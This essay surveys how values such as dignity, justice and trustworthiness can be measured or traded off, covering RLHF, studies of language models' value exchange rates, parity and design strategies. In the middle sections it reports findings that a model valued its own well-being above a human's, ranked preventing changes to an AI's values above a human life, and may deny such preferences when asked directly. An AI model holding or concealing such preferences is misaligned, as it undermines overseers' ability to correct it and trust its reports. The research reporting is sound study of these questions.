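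Early scientists measured the size of an earthquake by its effects. The Rossi–Forel scale had ten levels of intensity, identified by signs such as "general panic" or a great disaster. Scientists used residents' reports to map where the shaking was worst, and the maps helped communities decide where and how to build. But the scale was only ordinal, so nobody could show that the step from level 3 to 5 was as large as the step from 5 to 7. Different signs also sometimes gave different levels for the same place.

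In 1935 Charles Richter published a scale that gives each earthquake a single number:

M = log₁₀(A / A₀(d))

Here A is the largest amplitude that a seismograph records at distance d from the epicentre, and A₀(d) is the amplitude of a standard shock at that distance. M rises by one when the amplitude is ten times as large. Keiiti Aki's later moment scale measures a physical property of the source, the product of the area of the fault that slipped, how far it slipped and the rigidity of the rock. Seismologists can measure this property consistently across regions and instruments, and they have used it to discover details of the Earth's interior.

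Seismologists made this progress by changing the meaning of "earthquake size" from the shaking and destruction where people live to an event deep underground. The new number did little to show which streets were dangerous, and in this century seismologists have revived intensity scales, based on residents' reports, for that purpose.

Ohnesorge concludes that people who want measures to reflect stakeholders' values face a dilemma. If quantifying a concept successfully often requires redefining it in ways that no longer serve those values, then scientists must either set the values aside or, often, give up quantifying.

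One case is weak evidence for a claim about what happens "frequently". Ohnesorge replies, in effect, that the other side has no successful case, since nobody has shown that scales of well-being or mental health have real units. Nobody has shown this for scales of trust or dignity either.

The parallel with Richter's scale is closest for group parity, whose designers got an exact measure by narrowing justice to something they could count, a ratio of approval rates, much as Richter narrowed earthquake size. Seismologists gained a quantity that explained many different observations, but no one has found an underlying quantity of justice that parity ratios track. An agency that replaced justice with such a ratio would therefore lose much of what claimants care about without a similar gain. Warranted reliance is a better candidate for this kind of measurement because a system has an error rate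 whatever people think of it, though claimants will still want to know which errors lead to evictions.

The analogy does not hold for dignity. An earthquake releases the same energy whether or not anyone cares about it, and scientists could discover that their first idea of its size was crude. But if the people affected by a system found that a dignity scale omitted everything they meant by respect, its designers could hardly claim to have discovered what dignity really is, because they would be measuring something else.

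An agency can accept the other side of Ohnesorge's dilemma and do without units of measurement. Residents' intensity reports had no units and still saved lives. A yes-or-no requirement, such as having a conversation before sending any fraud notice, doesn't need units either, so claimants can help write such requirements without contradicting Ohnesorge's argument.

### Separate measures without a common scale

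Some researchers now report their results separately rather than combining them into a single score. Jenkins and Nericcio (2023), in *Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification*, propose a "Human Impact Scorecard" that can include both numbers and written assessments. In its conference abstract, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) criticises earlier evaluations for "single-metric reductionism" and describes a study of 27 language models on five dimensions, with 21,352 participants.

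The MIT Media Lab and its partners present the results of ImpactBench as a "nutrition label" for each model. They tested ten models in 48,540 conversations with simulated users. The models showed helpful behaviour in 69% of evaluations but avoided harmful behaviour in only 53%. The average of the two figures would be 61%, but a less helpful and safer model could get the same average, which would hide a difference that someone choosing a chatbot for a teenager would want to know.

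Separate measures can also help the agency improve a system. Suppose that over a year its wrongful rejections fall from 3% to 2%, while the share of claimants who say they felt humiliated rises from 4% to 7%. The two changes might cancel out in a composite score. If the agency sees both figures, it can look into the complaints and may find that most concern an automated phone menu, which doesn't affect accuracy. It can then replace the menu and keep the better decisions without having to weigh humiliation against wrongful rejections.

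For this to work, the agency needs a criterion for each measure, and most of the measures in the review had none. It might decide in advance to investigate whenever more than 5% of claimants report humiliation, or whenever one group faces twice as many rejections as another. Setting each threshold requires a judgement about only one value, so the agency doesn't need a common unit for all three.

But the complaints might be about the same intrusive questions that made the decisions more accurate. A hospital buyer in Jenkins and Nericcio's report has a similar problem choosing between two programs that detect eye disease, because one raises more false alarms and the other misses more cases. Exact figures for both kinds of error would show how the programs differ, but the buyer would still have to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one more case.

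## How do AI systems handle conflicts between these values?

A hospital buyer can weigh false alarms against missed cases before choosing a program. An AI system that acts on its own faces such conflicts while it works, often with nobody available to consult. In most systems, engineers have already settled these conflicts by training the system to score well on a single measure.

### How training turns several aims into one reward

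Developers train many language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, partly on people's preferences, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reviewers choose the better of two answers to the same request. Engineers then fit a reward model, a program that scores answers, so that the answers people choose tend to score higher. They then adjust the language model until its own answers score highly.

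Suppose the housing agency's chatbot has to tell a claimant that their claim has failed. One reply gives the exact reason, and another is vaguer but kinder. A reviewer who picks the exact reply may care most about accuracy, or may just dislike a phrase in the kinder one, but the reward model receives only the choice, without the reason for it.

In the usual version, the probability that a reviewer chooses answer x over answer y depends only on the difference between their rewards, r(x) and r(y):

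P = 1 / (1 + e^(r(y) − r(x)))

If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. If x's reward is higher by 1.1, it is 75%.

Goodman (2021) argues in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* that all machine learning needs a function that compresses everything good and bad about a result into one number. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, developers train a model to follow a set of written principles. Wang points out that this training still settles trade-offs between the principles with a single numerical reward.

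It is also hard to tell why someone made a recorded choice. Wang imagines a traveller choosing Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday. The same record could come from someone who preferred Lisbon from the start, someone who came to prefer it after some thought, or someone who picked it arbitrarily because they found the cities equally good or incommensurable.

A reward model fitted to such records can produce a ranking that the records don't support. Suppose the agency collects the same number of officials' choices for each pair of designs. The officials split evenly between A and B, and between B and A+, a version of A with clearer letters, but 75% choose A+ over A. No rewards fit all these results, because if A and B had equal rewards, A+ would have to beat B as often as it beats A. The best-fitting rewards predict that 67% would choose A+ over A, 58% A+ over B, and 58% B over A. The reward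 model therefore ranks B above A, and A+ above both, although the officials split evenly between A and B.

If all the officials had thought A and B equally good, most of them should have chosen A+ over B, so the small-improvement test rules out that explanation. But the figures fit at least two others. Each official may find B incommensurable with both versions of A and pick arbitrarily. Or half the officials may firmly prefer B to both versions of A, while the other half firmly prefer both versions of A to B. A single choice from each person cannot separate these two explanations, but asking the same people again a month later would help, since firm preferences should repeat more often than arbitrary picks.

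Some reviewers may not have a settled judgement to record. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines people's judgements of how harmful requests were, using pairs with the same meaning but different wording. In a pair about a nuclear reactor, for example, "boron control systems" may sound more alarming than "boron levels". The paper concludes that people formed their judgements on the spot from the wording. Goodman makes the same point about choices in general, citing research in which people's preferences changed depending on whether they chose between things or put a price on them.

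### The exchange rates of language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether a language model's choices fit together as if they came from one set of values. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and showed them in pairs to 23 models. They asked each model which "state of the world" it would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times and presented the options in both orders. They then gave each outcome an average utility and a variance, and checked how well these numbers predicted further choices.

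The predictions were more accurate for larger models. Larger models were also less likely to have circular preferences, such as preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. In the largest, the estimated chance of such a cycle was below 1%.

To find exchange rates, the researchers asked about different quantities of the same thing, such as lives in a particular country, and fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

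where N is the quantity and a and b describe how the model values it. An exchange rate is then the number of lives in one country that has the same utility as one life in another. OpenAI's GPT-4o traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, although Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny such preferences if someone asks directly.

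The exact figures need some caution because small errors in b can change them a lot. If a is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is e raised to the difference in b divided by a. A rate of ten to one then corresponds to a difference of 2.3a, and an error of 0.7a would change it to five to one or twenty to one. But even five to one is hard to reconcile with equal dignity.

The design also can't show whether a model finds two outcomes incommensurable, because the model has to choose one. Models with no clear preference often chose "A" whichever outcome it stood for, or always chose "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference, since counting it as a 50:50 split improved their predictions. But a model that found neither outcome better and didn't consider them equal could behave the same way. Mazeika and colleagues also use decisiveness as a sign of completeness, even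 though someone who is indifferent between a thousand pairs of outcomes has complete preferences without being decisive about any of them.

Asking a model which state of the world it prefers also fails to reveal constraints on how it would act. An official may think a world with five false accusations is better than one with 50, and still refuse to falsely accuse five families on purpose. A model with the same attitude would choose the world with five, and the researchers would record an exchange rate without learning that the model would refuse to make the accusations.

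*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) gives another reason not to infer too much from a model's readiness to choose. Most of the models it tested had near-perfect completeness, meaning they could compare almost any two options. But some did not treat two identical portfolios alike, even though there was no difference between them to justify a preference. Most of the open-weight models also tended to favour whichever option came first.

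### Do the rates stay the same?

Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities hardly changed when they translated the questions, altered the punctuation or placed the questions in long software logs. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) changed the task instead. They asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 50, either while writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video-blog script, or with no task at all.

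The overall ranking of outcomes barely changed between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The ratio between two outcomes' utilities also varied. For the median pair, the largest ratio in any context was 2.47 times the smallest, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 3.68 times. While writing a school essay, Claude ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions, compared with none when it had no task.

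Part of this variation comes from how the researchers measured it. They set the utility of "no change" to zero and divided one utility by another, so a small shift in a utility close to zero can change the ratio greatly. This may explain why the ratio for some pairs changed more than a hundredfold. The figures for money and lives are probably more reliable, because they compare every life with the same large sum. Even so, the amount of money a model treated as equal to a life varied across the five contexts by a median factor of 1.89.

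A rate can reasonably depend on context, since a hearing may justify a longer delay when a family faces eviction. But it is hard to see why a life should be worth more in a school essay than in a video blog. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the models' preferences changed or only their guesses about what the user wanted. Either way, the agency would learn little about how a model trades off lives or hearings in one setting by testing it in another.

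Tests of how a model weighs these values should also examine its behavior. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports earlier evidence that models' measured preferences matched the donation advice they gave and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. A model's questionnaire answers about trading one value against another may therefore predict its advice better than how well it performs tasks.

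All these methods assume that a model trades one value for another at some rate. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, estimates how many tokens of material gain a model would give up for an environmental benefit or for a smaller gap between payoffs. Researchers using such a method can find that the rate is high, low or unstable, but they can find that no rate exists only if the design allows for that result.

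### Stress tests of developers' written rules

Some developers publish a model specification, a document that describes how their models should behave. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested such documents by giving 12 leading models more than 300,000 scenarios in which they had to put one value ahead of another. Where the models disagreed strongly, they broke the specification five to 13 times as often as in other scenarios.

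The study attributes this to flaws in the specifications, such as principles that contradict each other, wording that developers can interpret in several ways, and rules too coarse to separate a good answer from a mediocre one. For example, an agency that told its chatbot to be completely frank and never to upset anyone would be giving it contradictory principles. Models from different companies tended to favour different values, even when their training had similar aims.

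Looking for cases where models disagree is an easy way to find gaps in a specification, but it misses any conflict that every model resolves in the same bad way. It can also make a reasonable difference look like a defect. If a frank reply and a gentle one are both acceptable, two models may choose differently without either being wrong. The developer could rewrite the rules to put frankness first, and the models would then agree more often, but their agreement would not be evidence that frankness should come first.

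### Why an optimiser misses hard choices

Wang thinks the difficulty is more fundamental than badly written rules. An agent that optimises a single score must treat any option as better than, worse than or equal to another. An agent that finds the Pareto set keeps equal and incommensurable options in the same set. Neither agent can identify when a choice is hard, which Wang calls the Identification Problem.

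Engineers can measure how evenly a model spreads its probabilities over the available actions, but this doesn't reliably identify hard choices. A 50:50 split could come from a hard choice, from missing information, or from two options that are equally good.

Wang describes three problems that follow:

- **Blockage:** developers cannot align an agent with people's values if those values have no precise weights and the agent needs precise weights to act.
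- **Untrustworthiness:** people may hesitate to rely on an agent that never finds a choice hard, just as they would worry about Sartre's student if he had left his mother without a second thought.
- **Unreliability:** an agent trained on people's choices may learn preferences that they never had.

The blockage problem can arise even when everyone is certain and agrees. A group of experts might all be certain that dignity deserves between 30% and 40% of the weight and that no single figure in that range is correct. An agent that gives dignity 36% would misrepresent their shared view, but its decisions might still be acceptable. If designs A and B are both permissible, the agent can choose A without misleading the experts, unless it tells them that A is better.

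Most of the untrustworthiness Wang describes is a feeling of suspicion, but a system can be worth relying on even if people feel uneasy about it. People have a better reason to distrust software that reports a winner its evidence doesn't support, because officials may then rely on a false ranking.

### Two weightings instead of one

Wang suggests giving an agent an ensemble of reward models with slightly different weights. Most ensembles decide by vote, but this one would require unanimity. If all the reward models rank the same option highest, the agent prefers that option, and if they disagree, the agent treats the choice as hard. The idea comes from Hájek and Rabinowicz's account of permissible orderings.

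For example, the panel gave the agency's Design A 9 for trustworthiness, 3 for dignity and 8 for justice, and gave Design B 5 for trustworthiness, 8 for dignity and 6 for justice.

| Weights (trustworthiness, dignity, justice) | A | A+ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 30%, 30% | 6.90 | 7.02 | 6.20 |
| 30%, 40%, 30% | 6.30 | 6.39 | 6.50 |

The reward models rank A and B differently, so the agent reports a hard choice. In A+, clearer letters raise trustworthiness from 9 to 9.3. Both models rank A+ above A, but they still rank A+ and B differently, as the small-improvement test requires. If the software team raised A's trustworthiness to 9.7, A's second total would be 6.51, both models would rank A above B, and the choice would no longer be hard.

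Each part of the ensemble is an ordinary optimiser, yet the ensemble as a whole can leave a pair of options unranked. This shows that the Identification Problem is a limit on agents with a single scoring function.

However, the ensemble only computes what follows from weights that people have chosen. With dignity at 30% and 35%, both reward models would rank A above B, and the choice would no longer count as hard. The ensemble may also classify a choice as hard when it isn't. A shopper who is truly indifferent between two baskets of fruit has one exact rate for trading apples against oranges, but if the designers gave the agent a range of rates, it would nearly always classify the choice between the baskets as hard. The designers have to know beforehand which trade-offs have an exact rate.

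Wang distinguishes the ensemble from robust optimisation, which engineers use when they think a correct set of weights exists but don't know what it is. The calculation can be much the same in both cases, but looking for more evidence helps only if correct weights exist. Wang offers the ensemble as a concept and hasn't tested it.

### Does the argument apply to language models?

A chatbot can describe a choice as hard and give reasons for each side. Wang accepts this but says the model is playing the part of someone who has to decide. It predicts text, and it has no holiday to enjoy or money to save. On this view, the argument about optimisers doesn't apply directly to language models, because they aren't choosing between the options.

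That reply is less convincing now that language models work as agents. If a model rejects a housing claim, the claimant loses the home whether or not the model has aims of its own. Wang also replies that, even if these models do make decisions, no study has shown that they can tell incommensurable options from equal ones. Experiments like those of Mazeika and colleagues could not have shown this, because they allowed only two answers.

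A model trained to maximise a single reward could still learn to flag hard choices, because the reward ranks the model's answers rather than the options those answers are about. For example, reviewers could give a higher reward to "Neither design is better, so an official should decide" than to "Choose A" or "Choose B".

The evidence so far suggests that models don't reliably recognize when a set of preferences leaves a question unanswered. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and OSS-120B) lists of somebody's preferences and asked questions about them, some of which had no answer that followed from the list. The models did much worse on those questions, and in several settings they almost never noticed that there was no answer.

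When neither of two bundles of goods was better item by item, all four models almost always ranked the bundle with the single best item higher, even if it contained only one item and the other contained 20. This ranking gives the best item lexical priority, an assumption the models rarely made explicit.

The models made different mistakes when asked whether a person preferred one item to another. Claude and Gemini often gave a definite answer when none followed, while GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B tended to say too readily that nothing followed. Adding the option "there is not enough information to decide" helped Gemini, but it led Claude to choose that option even when the list settled the question.

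These were puzzles about other people's stated preferences, with gaps in the information, so they don't directly test whether a model can identify incommensurable options. Developers have since released stronger models. But a system that doesn't detect a gap in a written list is unlikely to reliably detect one between dignity and speed.

The agency could run a fairly easy, direct test of whether a model can identify hard choices by letting it answer that neither design is better and that they are not equally good. The model should give this answer for A and B and for A+ and B, but not for B and design D, which drops every hearing to save a minute. Its answers should also stay the same when the wording or the task changes. Wang would object that passing the test only shows that the model can predict which choices people find hard. That ability would be enough for an agency that wants to know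 when to call an official.

### A "hard limit", robots and judges

Goodman concludes, more strongly than Wang, that AI "cannot, and should not, resolve" some choices. Goodman argues that AI needs a single number to optimise, that no such number represents options on a par, and that only people can commit to one side and so settle these choices. The main example is a hiring program that has to treat men and women fairly. Its designers must choose among more than 20 published definitions of fairness, some of which Goodman says are on a par.

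Goodman supports this with the proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that several definitions of fairness usually can't all hold at once. But the proof shows only that the definitions are incompatible, and one of them might still be the best for hiring. The ensemble also weakens the claim about single numbers, because a system with several scoring functions can at least detect a choice that it shouldn't settle. The claim that somebody has to take responsibility for the definition is still plausible, even if the definitions are not on a par.

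Laitinen and Sahlgren, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, expect parity to be hard for robots to learn because it is not transitive. Michelangelo may be on a par with Mozart, and Mozart with a slightly more creative Michelangelo, yet the more creative Michelangelo is better than the original. They conclude that developers would need huge datasets of human judgments about individual pairs. This seems too pessimistic, because the two weightings of the agency's designs produce the same pattern for A, B and A+ from a few scores and weights, without anyone having to label each pair.

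Laitinen and Sahlgren's argument about authority is stronger. People can create reasons by making promises, contracts and commitments, but Laitinen and Sahlgren deny that robots can. Designers can't fully supply this power in advance. If they program a robot always to choose P over R, it no longer treats that choice as hard, but it may then face a new hard choice between P and an improved version of R. A user could decide at the time, for instance if a delivery robot stopped and phoned them, but a robot that often needs such help is hardly autonomous. They end by suggesting that a robot might pick any option that is good enough, as long as it can recognise such options.

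In LSJ's *Apples, oranges and interdisciplinary teams*, Allan McCay, a legal scholar in Sydney, applies incommensurability to sentencing. A judge must consider both how blameworthy an offender is and how much protection the community needs, and no common unit measures both. A company could train software to copy past sentences, but McCay thinks it might go wrong in cases unlike the past ones. He says only that such work may be harder to automate.

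That caution is right, because McCay's argument concerns values rather than options. Blame and protection may have no common unit of measurement, but any competent judge can still see that 30 years in prison is too much for stealing a sandwich. Software could also rank that sentence below a lighter one. Cases are hard when two sentences both seem defensible, and McCay's argument doesn't show how common such cases are.

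### Chang's proposal and the Oxford project

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang accepts that machines will increasingly make choices for people and proposes that they should learn to recognise hard ones. Wang quotes a passage in which the machine "should halt its processing and await human input" when a choice is hard. A person would then commit to one option, creating a reason to choose it. In *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Cheng reports Chang's view that a machine could predict what someone would commit to, but that the prediction can't replace the commitment.

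In Chang's view, people may toss a coin if they are uncertain, if the options are incomparable or if a vague word leaves the matter open. If the options are on a par, how they compare never makes a coin toss permissible. A machine following this rule would have to tell parity from the other three cases, and philosophers still disagree about how to do that. The ensemble can't tell them apart because disagreement among its reward models is compatible with all four explanations. The agency would therefore have to flag all such choices and let officials decide what kind they were.

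In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interviewer objected that if AI systems go wrong only in hard cases, most of their decisions will be fine. Chang answered with the example of well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, partner and city. Each choice might be reasonable, but the child ends up living the life the parents wanted.

The answer works well for an app that gives career advice. It applies less directly to a housing agency, where the claimant doesn't choose the procedure. But the agency could have a similar problem if its software kept settling hard choices in favour of speed. After a few years, it would have a policy of putting speed before hearings, even though no official had adopted or defended that policy.

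Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes Chang's attempt to put the proposal into practice. Chang leads the project with the robotics researcher Nick Hawes, on a grant from the public funder UK Research and Innovation. The team is developing decision software that flags hard choices. In recruitment, one of its main examples, the software would stop when two candidates were on a par and prompt the hiring committee to say which values mattered most. The committee's reply would settle the case and change how the software handled later ones. The team is also prototyping an app that uses a language model to check whether a personal choice is hard, explain the values involved and prompt the user for commitments that could settle it.

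This early project was planned to last a year and use simplified "toy" models, and the Oxford Faculty of Law gives no test results. Chang told Cherwell that the repair would be expensive and would need a "fundamental rewiring" of how AI models work. That may be true of a planner built around one cost function. For a language model, it would make sense to try rewarding it for flagging hard choices before rebuilding it.

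### Choices that are too fast or too many

Wang objects to waiting for a person mainly because many systems exist to make decisions faster than people can. Suppose a self-driving car chooses its path ten times a second, and one choice in 1,000 is hard. It would need the driver's help 36 times an hour, and the driver would have a fraction of a second to reply each time. Handing over control so often would be dangerous, and there would be little point in the car driving itself. Wang thinks the same is probably true of automated trading and some medical and military systems.

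The housing agency is in a better position. If its software decides 100,000 claims a year and flags 2% of them, officials must review 2,000, or about eight each working day. A claimant can usually wait a day for an answer, although a family about to lose its home may not be able to.

Chang's rule forbids using the way the options compare as a reason to toss a coin, but it allows an arbitrary pick for other reasons, and Chang mentions saving time as one. That is a very good reason when a car has to act within a tenth of a second. Wang goes further and sees nothing wrong with picking arbitrarily when little is at stake, as in the choice between Lisbon and Barcelona.

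An arbitrary choice can still cause injustice if the software makes a new one for each claim. If it tossed a coin for every flagged claim, two families in the same situation might get different treatment, and no one could give them a reason. It would be fairer for officials to settle the common kinds of hard case once and apply the result to everyone, keeping individual review for claims that don't fit. As Laitinen and Sahlgren warn, new hard cases will arise under a rule made in advance, so the software would still have to detect them.

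## How can people decide without a common measure?

An official still has to make the hard choices that software flags. In *Design for values*, Van de Poel (2024) describes four strategies that designers use when values conflict. One is to make the values commensurable and pick the design with the best total. The other three don't need a common scale. Designers can accept any design that meets a minimum on every value, rethink what a value requires, or invent a design that avoids the conflict.

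A theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950 helps explain why designers need more than a ranking of designs on each value. Arrow was writing about voters, but the theorem also applies to values. Suppose designers rank three or more designs on each of several values and know nothing except these rankings. They want a method that turns any such set of rankings into a complete and consistent overall ranking. If X ranks above Y on every value, the method should put X above Y overall. Its ordering of X and Y should depend only on how those two designs rank against each other on each value, and no single value should always decide the result. Arrow proved that no method can meet all these conditions. Designers can avoid this result by measuring the values on comparable scales or by giving up the complete ranking.

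### Minimum thresholds

Designers who set a minimum for each value compare a design with each minimum separately, on that value's own scale. They don't need units, because an ordinal scale is enough to tell whether the design meets the minimum.

The housing agency might require that it rejects no more than 3% of valid claims and decides nine claims in ten within six weeks, and that nobody is refused without first speaking to an official. Design A, which has no hearings, fails the last requirement. Design B passes if the agency hires enough caseworkers to decide on time. Design C, the mixed design, gives hearings to only some claimants, so it passes only if everyone about to be refused gets one.

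Thresholds may leave several designs or none. On the panel's scores, a minimum of 5 for each value leaves B and C, a minimum of 6 leaves only C, and a minimum of 7 leaves none. Someone who sets the minimum after seeing the scores can therefore influence the result. It is safer to take the minimum from a law, a professional code or a moral obligation that people accepted before they knew which designs it would exclude.

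A threshold also implies an odd exchange rate between values. No gain in another value can make up for narrowly missing the threshold, and improvement beyond it counts for nothing. If a new version of B wrongly rejected 3.1% of valid claims but halved the wait for everyone, the agency would have to turn it down. That makes sense if 3% is the most that claimants can be asked to bear, but not if an official chose 3% only because it is a round number.

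*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) describes a dispute over where to set the confidence threshold for face recognition. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service, to compare members of Congress with a set of arrest photos. Of the members the software wrongly matched, 40% were people of colour. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used a lower threshold than Amazon recommended for such a high-risk task. But Amazon let customers set the threshold themselves, so the people in the photos had no say in how many false matches were acceptable.

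### Fixed constraints

A constraint excludes a design outright, so it doesn't require comparing values. Article 5 of the EU AI Act is a list of constraints. According to the unofficial guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amendment in 2026 added two prohibitions to the original eight. The new ones cover AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Both are due to start applying on 2 December 2026.

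Even these bans leave room for judgement. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law, prohibits selling a system intended for such material. But a provider may sell a general image generator that could foreseeably produce it if the system has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. This resembles the pair of rules that suited the housing agency, an absolute ban on deliberate violations and a standard of care for accidental ones.

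Constraints fail when every available option breaks at least one of them. More often, they leave more than one option. Designs A, B and C, for example, all satisfy a rule against knowingly making false accusations, so the agency would still have to choose among them.

### Redesigning the system

In the 1990s, refrigerator makers had to replace a coolant that damaged the ozone layer. They wanted a coolant that was not toxic, did not burn and broke down quickly in the atmosphere. In this family of chemicals, adding hydrogen makes a coolant break down faster but also makes it more flammable. Engineers set a minimum for each property, and one candidate, HFC-134a, met every minimum.

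Environmental groups objected that the coolant HFC-134a contributed too much to global warming. Greenpeace persuaded a manufacturer in the former East Germany to use a flammable coolant instead, and a German certification body approved the refrigerator as safe. Other European companies followed. They had changed their definition of safety from a coolant that doesn't burn to a low risk that the whole refrigerator will explode, a standard that a refrigerator with a flammable coolant could meet.

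The agency can ask a similar question about hearings. A claimant needs a hearing mainly to correct mistakes and answer the case against them, which matters most when the agency is about to refuse the claim. In a new design, E, software approves the claims that clearly qualify, and an official meets every other claimant before deciding. If 20,000 of 100,000 claims need a meeting, the agency holds a fifth as many meetings as under B. The other 80,000 claimants get an answer sooner, and auditors can check both groups.

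Design E reduces the conflict but doesn't end it. Two officials may still treat similar claimants differently, though in far fewer cases. Some people whose claims the software approves may also need to explain something that affects which home would be safe for them, so anyone should be able to ask for a meeting. The meetings would be a formality if officials always followed the software's advice, so the agency should record how often they depart from it.

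People can also cheat by redefining a value. The agency could call a comment box on the form a "hearing" and claim that the conflict had disappeared. To guard against this, it should ask whether the new version still does what made the old one valuable. A comment box fails this test because claimants can't use it to answer an accusation they haven't seen.

Slides published by KNVI, a Dutch association of information professionals, describe a real case in which redesign might help. A patient named Kathryn was refused opioids because the software NarxCare gave her a high risk score, probably based on medicine for her pets. A better explanation of the score might have exposed the mistake, but explanations can reveal private information. Showing the records behind a score only to the patient would reduce this conflict, at least when the records are all about that patient.

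The Delft Design for Values Institute's *Values Never Conflict, Only Practices Do* makes the most optimistic case for redesign. On this view, values conflict only through the practices that embody them, so people can often change the practice instead of sacrificing a value. This is a good reason to look for another design before weighing values against each other, but there may not be one. For example, if base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, no software can satisfy all the fairness criteria at once. Redesign also takes time, during which families are waiting for housing.

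### Committing to one of several acceptable designs

Value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues have developed since the 1980s, is a method for building moral values into technology. Designers identify the people a product will affect, find out what matters to them and test whether the product respects it. *Parity and the resolution of value conflicts in design* (2022) argues that this method and its usual additions give too little guidance when two designs are on a par, in Chang's sense.

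The paper's example compares two nuclear reactors. One scores 8 for security and 4 for sustainability, while the other scores 3 and 9. If 3 is an unacceptable level of security, the first reactor is the better choice. But if both reactors are acceptable and there is no exchange rate between the two values, the reactors may be on a par, in which case more analysis will not show that either is better. The people responsible can then commit themselves to, say, being a green community, which gives them a reason to choose the second reactor.

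Designers sometimes survey people about which features they want and which they strongly oppose, then follow the answers. The paper argues that what people prefer may not be what designers ought to do. But if the options are on a par, all of them are already acceptable, so a survey can properly settle the choice. The agency could therefore let claimants vote on whether to use B or E, but not on whether to falsely accuse five families.

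The paper assumes that parity exists. The agency doesn't have to, because it can rule out the unacceptable designs and then commit to one of the rest even if the designs are incomparable or "better" is vague.

Deciding who should make the commitment is harder. The paper suggests that the people affected by the choice should make it. A social media company could let each user choose between a news feed that shows opposing opinions and one that doesn't. The agency could let each claimant choose between software and a caseworker. But if the software takes two days and the caseworker takes nine weeks, a family facing eviction has no real choice.

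### Public deliberation and commitments

Van de Poel distinguishes conflicts between values from conflicts between people. Even a car designer working alone can face a conflict between values, since a lighter car uses less energy but has less room for safety features. People may disagree with each other about whether a value is relevant, how much it matters, what it means or what it requires of a particular design.

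People can settle disagreements over values by bargaining, but van de Poel warns that the result may suit the powerful and ignore people with little influence. Housing claimants often have little influence. Deliberation, in which people give one another reasons, can lead to what Rawls called an overlapping consensus. For example, a claimants' association might support hearings because they show respect, and an auditor because they catch mistakes. Both can accept a rule that nobody is refused without a hearing, even if they weigh dignity very differently.

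In a second version of *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) extend Chang's idea of a hard choice from one person to a group whose members have different interests and unequal power. But hard choices, in which a person finds the options on a par, are better kept separate from disagreements between people. If every claimant ranks design B first and every manager ranks design A first, none of them finds the designs on a par. The practical proposals in both versions are still useful for disagreements as well as hard choices.

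The main proposal is that developers should make commitments, meaning pledges to the people affected about how a system will work. People also need ways to dissent, so that they can challenge a commitment as well as report a fault. The 2019 version applies this to three stages:

- During design, developers decide with the people affected what the system may and may not take into account. If serious dissent remains, they should still be able to decide not to build it.
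- During training, the team agrees how much effort to spend on checking that the system solves the intended problem and how much on looking for hidden bias or misuse.
- After release, users need "exit", the ability to leave, and "voice", the ability to press for changes.

A person who dislikes a shopping app can delete it, but a housing claimant usually has no other agency to go to. Exit would mean going without help, so voice matters much more here. The agency might pledge to meet claimants before refusing them, publish a way to report broken pledges, and set a date for reconsidering the design. Dobbe and colleagues illustrate their framework with the Rekognition dispute but have not tested whether it leads to better decisions.

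People can deliberate without a common scale, but they may not reach agreement. Someone then has to decide, and should record the reasons. A useful record includes the designs the agency considered, which ones it excluded and why, what people lose under the chosen design, and who accepted that loss. Officials might write, "Under design E, approved claimants lose their automatic meeting. We accept this because most people will wait less, and anyone can still ask to be heard." If officials decide a similar case differently next year, they should have to explain what has changed.

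### The proportionality test

Courts have long had to decide whether a government may restrict one right for the sake of another aim. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, outline the principles that European courts use. Suppose the agency wants to record every benefit interview so that auditors can check whether caseworkers treat similar claims alike. A court could ask these questions in turn:

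1. Does a law allow the agency to record interviews?
2. Is the aim legitimate and in the public interest?
3. Do recordings help to achieve it?
4. Could a less intrusive measure achieve it as well?
5. Would the essence of the right to privacy survive?
6. Is the benefit in proportion to the loss of privacy?

The answer to question 4 depends largely on how the agency describes its aim. If it wants to know whether a particular kind of mistake occurs, recording everyone fails, because a random sample of 3,000 interviews will usually reveal the mistake. A sample is not enough if the agency wants to correct every mistake.

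Question 4 doesn't require a common scale, because the court ranks the two measures by how intrusive they are and, separately, by how well they work. Only question 6 requires the court to weigh unlike things against each other. German courts keep dignity out of that final step.

The EU's 2026 amendment applies this kind of test to its own new bans, which restrict freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business. It notes that the ban on intimate images covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people and exempts images made with consent, which helps show that the ban is no wider than necessary. But on the final question, the amendment simply declares that the restrictions "are proportionate".

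### Scalia's rock and Alexy's formula

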